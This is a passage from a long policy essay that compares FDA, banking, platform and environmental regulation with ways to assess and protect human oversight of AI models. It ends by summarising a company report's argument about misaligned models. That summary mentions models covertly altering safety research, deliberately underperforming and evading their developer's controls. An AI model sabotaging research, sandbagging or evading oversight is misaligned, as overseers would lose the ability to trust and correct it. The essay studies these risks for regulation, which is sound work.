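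FDA's comparison with tobacco-flavoured products may be the most useful thing to borrow. Suppose a developer wants to offer an agent that can change patients' appointments without asking anyone, but could also offer a version that asks first. The developer would have to show that letting the agent act alone adds enough benefit over the version that asks first to justify the extra loss of oversight, not just that the agent is better than no agent. It would need to test both versions with real staff, since the one that asks first could cause approval fatigue.

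The test is much harder to apply to society as a whole. FDA can weigh people quitting tobacco against people starting because both affect health, and researchers agree on how to measure deaths, disease and exposure to toxic substances. In the hospital example, the average makes sense only because all the radiologists do the same job. There is no agreed way to compare a loss of 10 points among radiologists with a gain of 10 points among judges.

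The model might also help the 100 hospitals find more cancers. An assessor who weighed that benefit against the damage to oversight would need to know how many more cancers found would justify a given amount of damage, and people will disagree about that. It is better to report the two results separately and leave the trade-off to the decision-maker.

### How FDA rates antibiotics for farm animals

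Antibiotic effectiveness is probably the closest parallel to human oversight among the things regulators already protect. When a farmer treats a flock, the drug kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. The farmer gets healthier birds, but a stranger may later catch an infection that the drug no longer cures. Millions of treatments can ruin a drug's effectiveness even though each one makes almost no difference. In the United States, animals consumed an estimated 70 per cent of all antibiotics in 2015, according to Food Safety Magazine. Drug-resistant *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, infected an estimated 448,400 people there in 2019.

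Before FDA approves an antibiotic for animals that people eat, it must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" to human health. Its Guidance 152, which dates from 2003, describes one way for a company to assess this. The revised version, FDA's *Evaluating the Safety of Antimicrobial New Animal Drugs* (2026), keeps three ratings:

- **Release** is the chance that using the drug will make resistant bacteria emerge or multiply in the animals. In this guidance, the word refers to bacteria and not to putting a product on the market. The rating depends on such things as how the drug works and how easily bacteria pass on resistance.
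- **Exposure** is the chance that people will take in the bacteria with their food. It combines how often the food is contaminated with how much of it people eat.
- **Consequence** depends on how important the drug is in human medicine. A drug is critically important if it belongs to a class that is the only treatment, or one of few, for serious infections.

The company rates release and exposure as low, medium or high, then combines all three ratings into an overall risk. FDA's 27 possible combinations reduce to this table:

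| Release and exposure | Important drug | Highly important drug | Critically important drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | Low | High |
| One low, one medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Both medium, or only one high | Medium | Medium | High |
| Both high | Medium | High | High |

An imaginary antibiotic for chickens shows how the ratings combine. Americans eat a lot of chicken, and about 18 per cent of whole carcasses tested positive for *Campylobacter* in 2020, which FDA ranks as medium contamination. High consumption and medium contamination give a high exposure rating. If the release rating is medium and the drug is highly important, the overall risk is medium. If the drug is critically important, the overall risk is high whatever the release and exposure ratings are.

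FDA can still approve a drug with a high rating. It decides these cases individually, and can require a prescription, limit the drug to short treatments of individual animals, or monitor resistance after approval. It may also refine the rating, for example by considering whether doctors use the drug to treat foodborne infections. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Evaluating the Microbial Food Safety Risks* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the new version warns against basing risk management on a drug's importance alone.

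Two of FDA's choices are especially relevant to oversight. First, a company that has too little information about a factor in the release rating should assume that the factor is high. Second, FDA describes the overall risk in words instead of a single number because loss of effectiveness is difficult to measure. A regulator can therefore protect a shared good without measuring exactly how much of it is left.

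### The withdrawal of enrofloxacin

Enrofloxacin, which Bayer sold as Baytril, is an antibiotic for sick poultry. It is nearly identical to Cipro, an important antibiotic for people, according to The Poultry Site's *Bayer Commended for Ending 5-Year Opposition to FDA Ban* (2005). FDA had approved the drug but later found that its use in poultry made *Campylobacter* resistant. Infection Control Today's *FDA Announces Final Decision About Antimicrobial Drug Used to Treat Bacterial Infections* (2005) reports that the share of human *Campylobacter* infections resistant to enrofloxacin's class of drugs had risen significantly since the approval.

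FDA proposed to withdraw the approval in October 2000, three years before it published Guidance 152, and Bayer asked for a formal hearing. By law, FDA's veterinary centre first had to produce new evidence that raised serious questions about the drug's safety. Once it did, Bayer had to prove that the drug was safe, and would lose if the evidence left this in doubt.

An administrative law judge found against Bayer. According to FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*, the agency's head ordered the withdrawal on 27 July 2005, under a provision for drugs no longer shown to be safe in light of new evidence. A month later, poultry veterinarians and others petitioned FDA to delay the order. Bayer stopped contesting the withdrawal in early September, and it took effect on 12 September. Briceno (2012), in *Superbug Me*, cites a campaign group that called the withdrawal FDA's first ban on a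 farm drug because of antibiotic resistance in people.

The Animal Health Institute, an industry group, objected in its *AHI Statement Regarding Final Decision By The Commissioner On Fluoroquinolones In Poultry* (2005) that farmers had lost an important treatment and that more birds would suffer and die. This was a real drawback, but it doesn't address whether the drug was safe for people, which is what the law required Bayer to show.

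Although the burden of proof favoured FDA, Bayer kept its approval for almost five years after the agency proposed to end it, and resistant bacteria could go on spreading in the meantime. A similar rule for AI would need a way to limit a model's use while a dispute continues.

### Rating a model as FDA rates an antibiotic

The three ratings carry over to oversight more easily than the sums in the tobacco test do:

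| Rating | Farm antibiotic | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Resistant bacteria emerge in treated animals | People who work with the model stop catching its mistakes |
| Exposure | People eat contaminated food | Uncaught mistakes reach people who depend on those overseers |
| Consequence | The drug is one of few treatments for a serious infection | The overseers are one of few protections against serious harm |

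A hospital might use the same model to read scans and write appointment letters. If a radiologist is the only person who checks the scans, that check is critically important and the risk is high, even if the other two ratings are low. Patients can notice a wrong date in a letter themselves. If mistakes in the letters are unlikely to get past staff (low release), some would reach patients (medium exposure), and the check is important but not critically so, the overall risk is low.

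The two uses need different ratings, which is a problem for a frontier model. FDA approves a drug for particular animals and conditions, but a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses. A developer that sells to hospitals under contract could allow letters and restrict scans. If it published the weights, it could state the same restriction but would have little power to enforce it.

Some safeguards for AI models could be based on FDA's limits on the extent of antibiotic use. The agency treats a short course for one animal as low use and anything given to a whole flock as high use. A developer could likewise begin with a three-month trial in a few wards instead of supplying every hospital. During the trial, radiologists could read some scans without the model to stay in practice.

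Resistance also extends to related drugs, which is why an antibiotic for chickens could endanger the use of Cipro in people. Something similar may happen with AI if people who get used to trusting one assistant also check others less carefully. An assessor could test this by training reviewers with one company's model and then planting mistakes in the output of another company's model. If these reviewers miss more mistakes than reviewers without that training, the companies are weakening the same shared habit of careful checking, and separate assessments of each model would understate the damage.

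Assuming the worst when evidence is missing would give developers a strong reason to measure oversight. But at first nearly every model would have a high release rating, because few professions collect the figures, so the rating would do little to distinguish dangerous models from fairly harmless ones. An assessor should mark such a rating as "high for lack of data", so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of harm.

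The comparison with antibiotics is weakest on measurement. FDA cannot easily measure a drug's loss of effectiveness in society, but laboratories have standard methods for testing whether a strain of bacteria is resistant, and a national programme monitors resistance over time. There is no comparable standard for when a radiologist or a court has lost the ability to oversee a model, so two careful assessors could rate the same evidence differently. They could reduce the disagreement by defining the ratings beforehand, though the cutoffs would still be a matter of judgement. For instance, they could call a fall of 5 to 10 percentage points in the share of planted errors caught "medium" and any larger fall "high".

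Both of FDA's cases also took about five years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that started over with each model would usually be judging one that customers had already replaced. FDA avoids some of this work with antibiotics because it doesn't normally require a new resistance assessment for a generic copy or a minor change to an approved drug. Letting AI developers decide which changes are minor would be risky, since an update that customers hardly notice can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A short, fixed set of tests, with both monitors and human reviewers, could determine which updates need a full assessment.

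## Tests for damage to a whole system: banks, online platforms and the environment

The FDA uses its tests for tobacco and farm antibiotics to decide whether a company may sell one product. Other regulators look first at a whole system that many firms can damage together. Bank regulators score each large bank by the damage its failure would do. The European Union requires online platforms to assess their own effects on public life, and environmental agencies add up the effects of many projects on the same river or forest.

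### Scoring a bank by the damage its failure would do

A large bank that fails can bring down others that lent to it, so governments often rescue large banks. The prospect of rescue encourages these banks to take more risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, therefore scores the world's largest banks every year. Banks that score above a cut-off must hold extra capital, meaning they must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses.

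The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The score reflects how much a bank's failure would hurt the world economy and ignores how likely the bank is to fail. It has five categories, each worth 20 per cent, which contain 13 indicators between them. On each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

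indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000

A bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, then average the five categories.

Deutsche Bank makes a useful example because it recently crossed a boundary. Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report Q4 2024* gives the bank's own amounts, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the sample totals. In 2024 the bank made €144.6 trillion of the sample's €3,449 trillion in payments, which is a score of 419. It also scored 165 for assets under custody (investments it looks after for clients), 303 for underwriting (helping companies to sell new shares and bonds) and 85 for trading volume. These four indicators measure substitutability, or how hard the bank would be to replace. Payments and custody count double:

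substitutability = (2 × 419 + 2 × 165 + 303 + 85) ÷ 6 ≈ 259

| Category | What it covers | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 120 | 118 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 335 | 252 |
| Interconnectedness | Dealings with other financial firms, and securities issued | 117 | 114 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading | 236 | 259 |
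| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 362 | 346 |
| Overall score | Average of the five | 234 | 218 |

The cut-off is 130. Banks scoring from 130 to 229 are in bucket 1 and need extra capital worth 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Those from 230 to 329 are in bucket 2 and need 1.5 per cent, and the requirement rises with each bucket, to 3.5 per cent in bucket 5. Deutsche Bank drops from bucket 2 to bucket 1 on these figures, and Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025) confirms that it did so on that year's official list. The official score may differ slightly, because the bank published its 2024 amounts before regulators had reviewed them.

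Supervisors can override the formula, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can verify. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, then makes the final decisions with national authorities and publishes the list each November. The 2026 list has 29 banks, and JPMorgan is the only one in bucket 4 (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, 2026). Regulators try to keep bucket 5 empty to discourage banks from growing into it (Portfolio, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, 2026).

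### What the bank score misses

Deutsche Bank's total exposures grew by 6 per cent in 2024, but its size score fell because exposures across the sample grew by nearly 8 per cent. Scores based on each bank's share of the total would not change if every bank doubled in size, so they can be used to rank banks but not to tell whether the system as a whole has become more dangerous.

The bank's overall score fell almost entirely because its foreign derivative claims dropped from €245 billion to €63 billion and its foreign derivative liabilities fell by a similar amount. Its total derivatives grew slightly over the same year, so it is hard to tell whether its failure would now do less damage. The change may also have little effect on the capital it must hold, because Germany separately requires 2 per cent for the bank's importance at home, and only the higher of the two requirements applies.

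The Basel Committee also weakened its substitutability category by capping the score at 500. It did so after finding in 2013 that the category affected banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting more than it had intended. A bank that would otherwise score 1,500 in the category loses 200 points from its overall score, the width of two buckets, although these banks are the hardest for others to replace.

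The method also responds slowly. A bank that moves up on the 2026 list, which uses figures from the end of 2025, does not have to meet its higher requirement until January 2028. Supervisors also need other tools to judge how likely a bank is to fail. Credit Suisse, for example, was in the lowest bucket on the 2022 list, and four months later the Swiss authorities had to arrange its rescue by UBS.

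### How MetLife overturned its designation

The United States has a separate procedure for large financial companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis, can designate such a company for stricter supervision if its financial distress could threaten the country's stability. In July 2013, FSOC told the insurer MetLife that it was considering designating the company. MetLife's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages, but the council voted 9 to 1 in December 2014 to designate the company.

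MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge rescinded the designation. As Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, explained, FSOC had gone wrong in three ways:

- **It abandoned its own guidance.** FSOC had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, using its debts, its access to cash and the supervision it already faced. With MetLife, it looked only at what would happen once distress had begun, and it denied having changed its approach.
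- **It never estimated the losses.** FSOC added up what other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, and declined to deduct $48.7 billion in collateral. It did not project who would lose how much, or how those losses would damage the economy.
- **It ignored the cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars.

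Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC lost on that point because it had promised in its guidance to estimate how likely a failure was. It could have changed that policy if it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons. The ruling does not mean that every regulator must make such an estimate, and the Basel Committee chooses not to.

The government appealed. FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the law allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises, and that the guidance had never committed the council to estimating likelihood or specific losses. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that must forecast a crisis in detail may never act before one. But no appeals court ruled on it, because the government dropped the appeal in 2018. Paul, Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016) had warned that the judgment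 could seriously hamper later designations. FSOC had designated four companies, and by the end of 2018 it had withdrawn or lost all four designations.

The test has since changed with the presidency. FSOC issued guidance in 2019, under President Trump, that made designation harder, and replaced it in 2023, under President Biden. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to restore most of the 2019 guidance. FSOC would first try to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurs, and designate a company only if that fails. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that FSOC would also weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company is to fall into financial distress, in line with the MetLife ruling.

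### Platforms that assess their own effects on society

The EU's Digital Services Act does not give platforms a score. It names the things they might harm and makes them investigate. The duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess four groups of systemic risk that its design, algorithms or users might create:

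- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The platform must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, such as changing how it recommends posts. An outside auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance every year. The platform publishes its assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

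The duty to assess new features has had one clear success. In spring 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings in April because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, particularly for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the whole EU. The Commission acted within weeks of the launch and did not have to wait for proof that anyone had become addicted.

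The yearly assessments have been less impressive. The largest platforms had to complete their first by the end of August 2023, but the public saw them only in November 2024. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of non-profit organisations, found that platforms wrote a great deal about harmful posts by users and much less about risks from their own design, such as recommendation systems. It also found that they gave too little data for outsiders to check whether their safeguards worked, and little sign that they had consulted the people affected.

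These weaknesses come partly from the law, which requires a platform to consider harm to civic discourse but does not specify how to measure civic discourse or how much harm is too much. A platform can therefore describe a risk, list its existing policies and conclude that the remaining risk is low. An auditor can confirm that the platform followed the steps but has no agreed figure to check the conclusion against.

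Enforcement of Articles 34 and 35 has moved slowly outside the TikTok rewards case:

| Date | Platform | The Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | TikTok | Opened an investigation into how it managed risks to elections, after Romania annulled a presidential vote |
| July 2025 | Temu | Found provisionally that its assessment of illegal products relied on general industry information and not on its own marketplace |
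| January 2026 | X | Opened an investigation into whether it had assessed the risks of its AI model, Grok, before adding the model's features |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Found provisionally that it had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users |

The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches, including a misleading verification badge and barriers to researchers who wanted data. This suggests that it is easier to prove that a platform withheld data than that it poorly assessed its effects on democracy.

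### Judging a project together with its neighbours

Environmental agencies have longer experience with harm that builds up. A river may survive waste from one factory but not from twenty. In a cumulative-effects assessment of a new project, an agency chooses a resource such as a fish population, sets an area and a period, and lists the other projects that affect that resource. It then judges the new project's effect when added to theirs.

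Regulations issued in 1978 under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required American agencies to consider a project's impact "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carried those out. In 2002, a federal appeals court applied the rule to an airport planned near Zion National Park in Utah. The Federal Aviation Administration had compared the airport's noise with that of the older airport it would replace, and found little difference. The court sent the decision back because the agency had not considered the total noise over the park, including noise from all other flights.

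Even then, the rule had a serious weakness because the Act requires agencies to study damage but not to prevent it. An agency could accurately describe a river's decline and still approve the next factory.

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality removed its regulations, including this rule, in April 2025, after President Trump told it that January to propose withdrawing them. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Act still requires them to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the council advised in February 2025 that this applies whether or not the effects are labelled cumulative. But agencies no longer have a common definition that obliges them to add up the effects of separate projects.

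The Supreme Court gave federal agencies more freedom in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it should have examined more closely the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part rejected that ruling. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one before it, and that courts must defer substantially to agencies on the scope of these studies.

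Cumulative assessment survives the ruling. The dispute was about other projects that the railway might lead to, and the Court accepted that a project's own effects count even if they appear later or far downstream. But the ruling makes a successful challenge like the one over Zion much less likely, because an agency that sets a narrow boundary for its assessment can now expect a court to accept it.

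The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires a developer to describe how a project's effects combine with those of existing or approved projects, but not those of projects that are merely foreseeable. The Habitats Directive, which protects certain natural sites, is stricter because it also limits what authorities can approve. They must consider a project "in combination with other plans or projects" and may normally approve it only if they are sure that it will not damage the site's integrity. They can make an exception for an overriding public interest if no alternative exists and they compensate for the damage.

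Even this limit can fail if authorities count on improvements that have not happened. In the Netherlands, nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry damages protected heaths and bogs. From 2015, authorities allowed new sources of nitrogen under a national programme because they expected restoration work and cleaner farming to make room for them. In May 2019, the country's highest administrative court ruled that the programme could not be used to justify permits, because the benefits had not been certain when authorities relied on them. Thousands of building and farming projects stalled.

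### Scoring society's dependence on one model

The Basel method's most useful idea for AI is to separate the damage a failure would do from its likelihood. Developers can't yet estimate how often a model will fail in ways nobody has tested, but they and their customers can find out who depends on it. Suppose a health regulator scores two models that read scans, using invented figures:

| Share of the national total | Model A | Model B |
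|---|---|---|
| Scans that AI reads | 30% | 30% |
| Other hospital software that relies on a scan-reading model | 20% | 20% |
| Scans at hospitals that could not return to their old method within a month | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 20% |

The models are equally popular, but Model A scores twice as high because so many of the hospitals using it have nothing to fall back on. A higher score could bring stricter duties, as it does for banks, which must hold more capital. Hospitals that use Model A might have to keep more radiologists practised at working without AI, perhaps at the developer's expense.

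The regulator should add together all the products built on the same underlying model, as the Basel Committee counts a banking group as one bank. Otherwise ten small products could each score low on the test yet all fail on the same day. The regulator can do this when the developer runs the model and knows its customers, but nobody has a full list of who uses published weights.

The objection to applying the bank score to AI models is that a model can weaken oversight by working well, whereas a bank does its damage by failing. A dependence score would show how much it could matter if radiologists lost their skill, but not whether they were losing it. Like the bank score, it would also miss growth in total use, because every model's share stays the same if all hospitals double their use of AI. A regulator would therefore need absolute figures as well as shares, along with the proportion of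 planted errors that radiologists still catch.

A new model also has no users yet, so before release its score could only be forecast from the previous model's customers. On the banks' timetable, the stricter duties would take effect after several newer models had replaced the one being scored. The score would work better as a quarterly check on models already in use, with duties that apply to the developer and carry over to its next model.

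A regulator that relied on such a score could easily repeat FSOC's mistake. If it reported that 500 hospitals use a model, it would only be listing exposures. It would also have to explain how a fault would get past the radiologists, and estimate how many patients the fault would reach and what the proposed restriction would cost hospitals that benefit from the model.

### Naming oversight as something to protect

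The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly and leaves developers to decide whether the definition covers human oversight. A law modelled on the Digital Services Act could instead require developers to assess each of the five components of oversight every year and before major changes. Letting an agent alter patients' records without asking first would be a major change, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

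The platforms' record is good reason to expect vague reports from developers. A developer could write that it takes oversight seriously, list its monitoring tools and call the remaining risk low. Requiring a measurement for each item named in the law would fix this by giving auditors something to check. For instance, a developer could have to report what share of planted errors reviewers caught with and without the model, how many reviewers were tested and who tested them.

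A second objection is that an AI developer often sells to a hospital or a software company and sees little of what happens there, whereas TikTok can study its users directly because it runs the app they use. The duty would have to extend to large customers, or at least require them to share their results. A threshold of 45 million users would also miss a model that only a few courts use, even though it could severely affect those courts. A better threshold would count everyone who depends on the overseers that use the model, such as courts, rather than only the people who type into it.

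### Assessing releases together

Cumulative assessment addresses small losses that add up, as with the ten releases that each lowered an indicator by 3 per cent. A developer that compares its new model only with the one it replaces may truthfully report almost no change, as the aviation agency did in the Zion case when it compared the new airport only with the old one. The assessor would also ask how much scrutiny the hospital's staff can still manage while using all the other AI products in the building.

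The assessor then has to decide which other models to include. The American phrase "reasonably foreseeable" would cover models that rivals are about to release, but developers keep those plans secret. The EU's "existing or approved" is easier to apply, but in most places nobody approves frontier models, so the assessment would include only those already on the market. To include more planned models, a regulator could require developers to disclose in confidence what they plan to release in the next six months. It could then assess those models together and publish their combined effect without naming any of them.

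Authority is a harder problem. In the Utah railway case, the regulator could approve or refuse the line but had no power over the oil wells. Likewise, a health regulator can restrict a model in hospitals but can't stop a social media company from teaching the same doctors to trust AI at home. If each regulator counts only what it controls, each will see a small part of the decline and none will have to act on the whole. A single body would need the power to set a limit across sectors, and no such body exists for human oversight.

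Developers may also offer to offset the damage, for example by paying to retrain reviewers. An assessor should count such programmes only once tests show that the reviewers have improved. The Dutch authorities issued permits on the basis of benefits they only expected, and a regulator that allowed a release because training was due next year would be taking the same risk.

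## Who has to prove what

Bayer lost its approval for enrofloxacin because it could not show that the drug was safe, whereas FSOC lost to MetLife because it had not adequately justified its own decision. The rules determined who would lose if the danger stayed in doubt, so nobody had to establish exactly how dangerous the drug or the insurer was.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong that side's evidence must be for it to win. Debates about AI tend to focus on the burden, such as whether developers should have to prove their models safe. Requiring such proof means little until someone specifies how safe a model must be and how strong the evidence for its safety must be.

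### How the rules can decide a case

Let B be the benefit society loses by wrongly withholding a harmless model, L the loss from wrongly releasing a harmful one, and p the probability that the model does serious damage. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of p × L, and withholding it an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, so release is worthwhile if:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the limit is 1 per cent.

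Suppose that 5 per cent of frontier models would seriously damage oversight. A test catches 80 per cent of the harmful models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Chance that such a model is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

A developer who must show that the probability of damage is below 1 per cent cannot do so even for a model that passed the test, so no model reaches the market. If the government must instead show that damage is more likely than not, every model reaches the market, because the government cannot meet that standard even for a model that the test flagged. Under either rule, the test result does not affect whether a model is released.

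The next table counts the cost of each rule, if a wrongly withheld model costs 1 unit and a wrongly released one costs 99.

| Rule | Harmful models released | Harmless models withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show less than 1% (nothing released) | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Release whatever passes the test | 10 | 95 | 1,085 |
| Government must show more than 50% (everything released) | 50 | 0 | 4,950 |
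| Release whatever passes two independent tests | 2 | about 181 | about 379 |

With these losses, refusing every model is slightly better than relying on one test, but adding a second test is much better than either. A model that passes both has a 0.26 per cent chance of being harmful, so its developer would meet the 1 per cent standard. This is a practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because they can run the second test and the burden would give them a reason to do so. The second test helps only if it catches harmful models that the first one misses.

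The result also depends on the assumed share of harmful models, and nobody has the data to tell whether that share is 4 or 5 per cent. If it were 4 per cent instead of 5, a model that passed one test would have a 0.9 per cent chance of being harmful, and the developer would win.

The burden of proof matters most when credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the limit. If everyone agreed that the risk was 1.2 per cent, a 1 per cent limit would block the model whoever had to prove the point. But if credible estimates run from 0.5 to 3 per cent, neither the developer nor the government can show which side of the limit the risk is on, so whoever bears the burden loses.

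### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI has sometimes put a heavy burden of proof on itself. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. It did this weeks before it confirmed the rating. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is the strictest possible standard, because no test can reduce a probability to zero. In practice, someone at OpenAI decides when the remaining chance is small enough to ignore.

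A safety case puts the burden on the developer in a more organised way. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. For a model that reads scans, the main claim might be that radiologists will catch at least 80 per cent of its serious mistakes throughout the next year. That would depend on four smaller claims:

- in a trial, radiologists caught 85 per cent of the planted mistakes
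- the planted mistakes resembled the ones the model really makes
- radiologists elsewhere will do as well as those in the trial
- their rate will not fall by more than 5 points before the next test

If each of the four steps is 95 per cent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. A reader can therefore find every step convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

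The developer usually decides whether its own safety case is good enough. Anthropic's scaling policy, for instance, relies on the company making a "strong argument" that risks are under control. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends mainly on trust. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned this autumn. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that new rules alone won't fix this and that people also need to look at the companies' culture.

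### What the government would have to prove

Anthropic's draft federal law puts the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and a federal judge in Washington would decide.

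A judge could be almost certain that a 30 per cent risk exists while thinking that the damage probably won't happen. If the law requires only a foreseeable risk, the government might win against the flagged model in the example. But the word "imminent" in the law would exclude nearly all slow damage, such as a loss of skill over several years.

Critics have focused on how much the government would have to show. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. There is still a fair argument for involving a judge, because a president could use the blocking power against a company he dislikes. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced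 it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The main rival proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz regards the draft as a variation on the act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts the draft would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law.

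Neither proposal is in force. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce it, but the wording on the burden and standard of proof may change, so an assessor should check the latest text.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) both set them out:

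1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
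4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the period, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Under Amodei's proposals, a regulator that wants to block a model after testing would presumably have to show that the risk is unacceptable, while a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards have kept up with the model's capabilities. Amodei leaves a qualified agency to set the thresholds and suggests no figures, so the standard of proof is still undecided.

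The waiting period works differently because at first nobody has to prove anything. A developer waits whether or not anyone has found a danger, which suits risks that testers don't yet know how to measure. The length matters a great deal because studies can take months. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not into 60 days, or into the 14 days that Anthropic is now trying out on its own models. The wait applies only to building successors, so a hospital could still start using the model on the day of its release.

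These principles would require more of developers than Anthropic's October draft bill. Politico reported that the draft would override certain state laws, but Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. No safety case would be good enough for a banned model. People would instead argue about whether a particular model is too powerful to control, and the bill would still need a rule about who has to prove that.

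| Rule or proposal | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | What that party must show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice | The developer | The model has not reached the capability level |
| Safety case | The developer | The model is safe enough for a stated use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government | A foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm |
| Amodei's rule on testing | Probably the government | An unacceptable risk |
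| Amodei's rule on capability thresholds | Probably the developer | Safeguards that match the model's capability |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody at first | Nothing until the period ends |

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments that a company's models are safe enough. It covers models that existed on 15 July. The section on misalignment concerns two of them, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic asks whether either model could use its access inside an organisation to make a catastrophe more likely, for example by secretly altering the results of safety research.

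Anthropic makes eight claims in its argument. It separates misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates misalignment that would appear in many situations from misalignment limited to particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would cause and whether safeguards would stop that harm.

| Claim | Main support | Weak point |
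|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests and monitors have not found any | A model that had them might pass the same tests |
| 2. Known misalignment will probably do little harm | Bad behaviour so far looks like excessive effort to finish a task | Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect |
| 3. Severe misalignment in many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the training process and an alignment assessment | Much of this assumes that researchers would see the misalignment |
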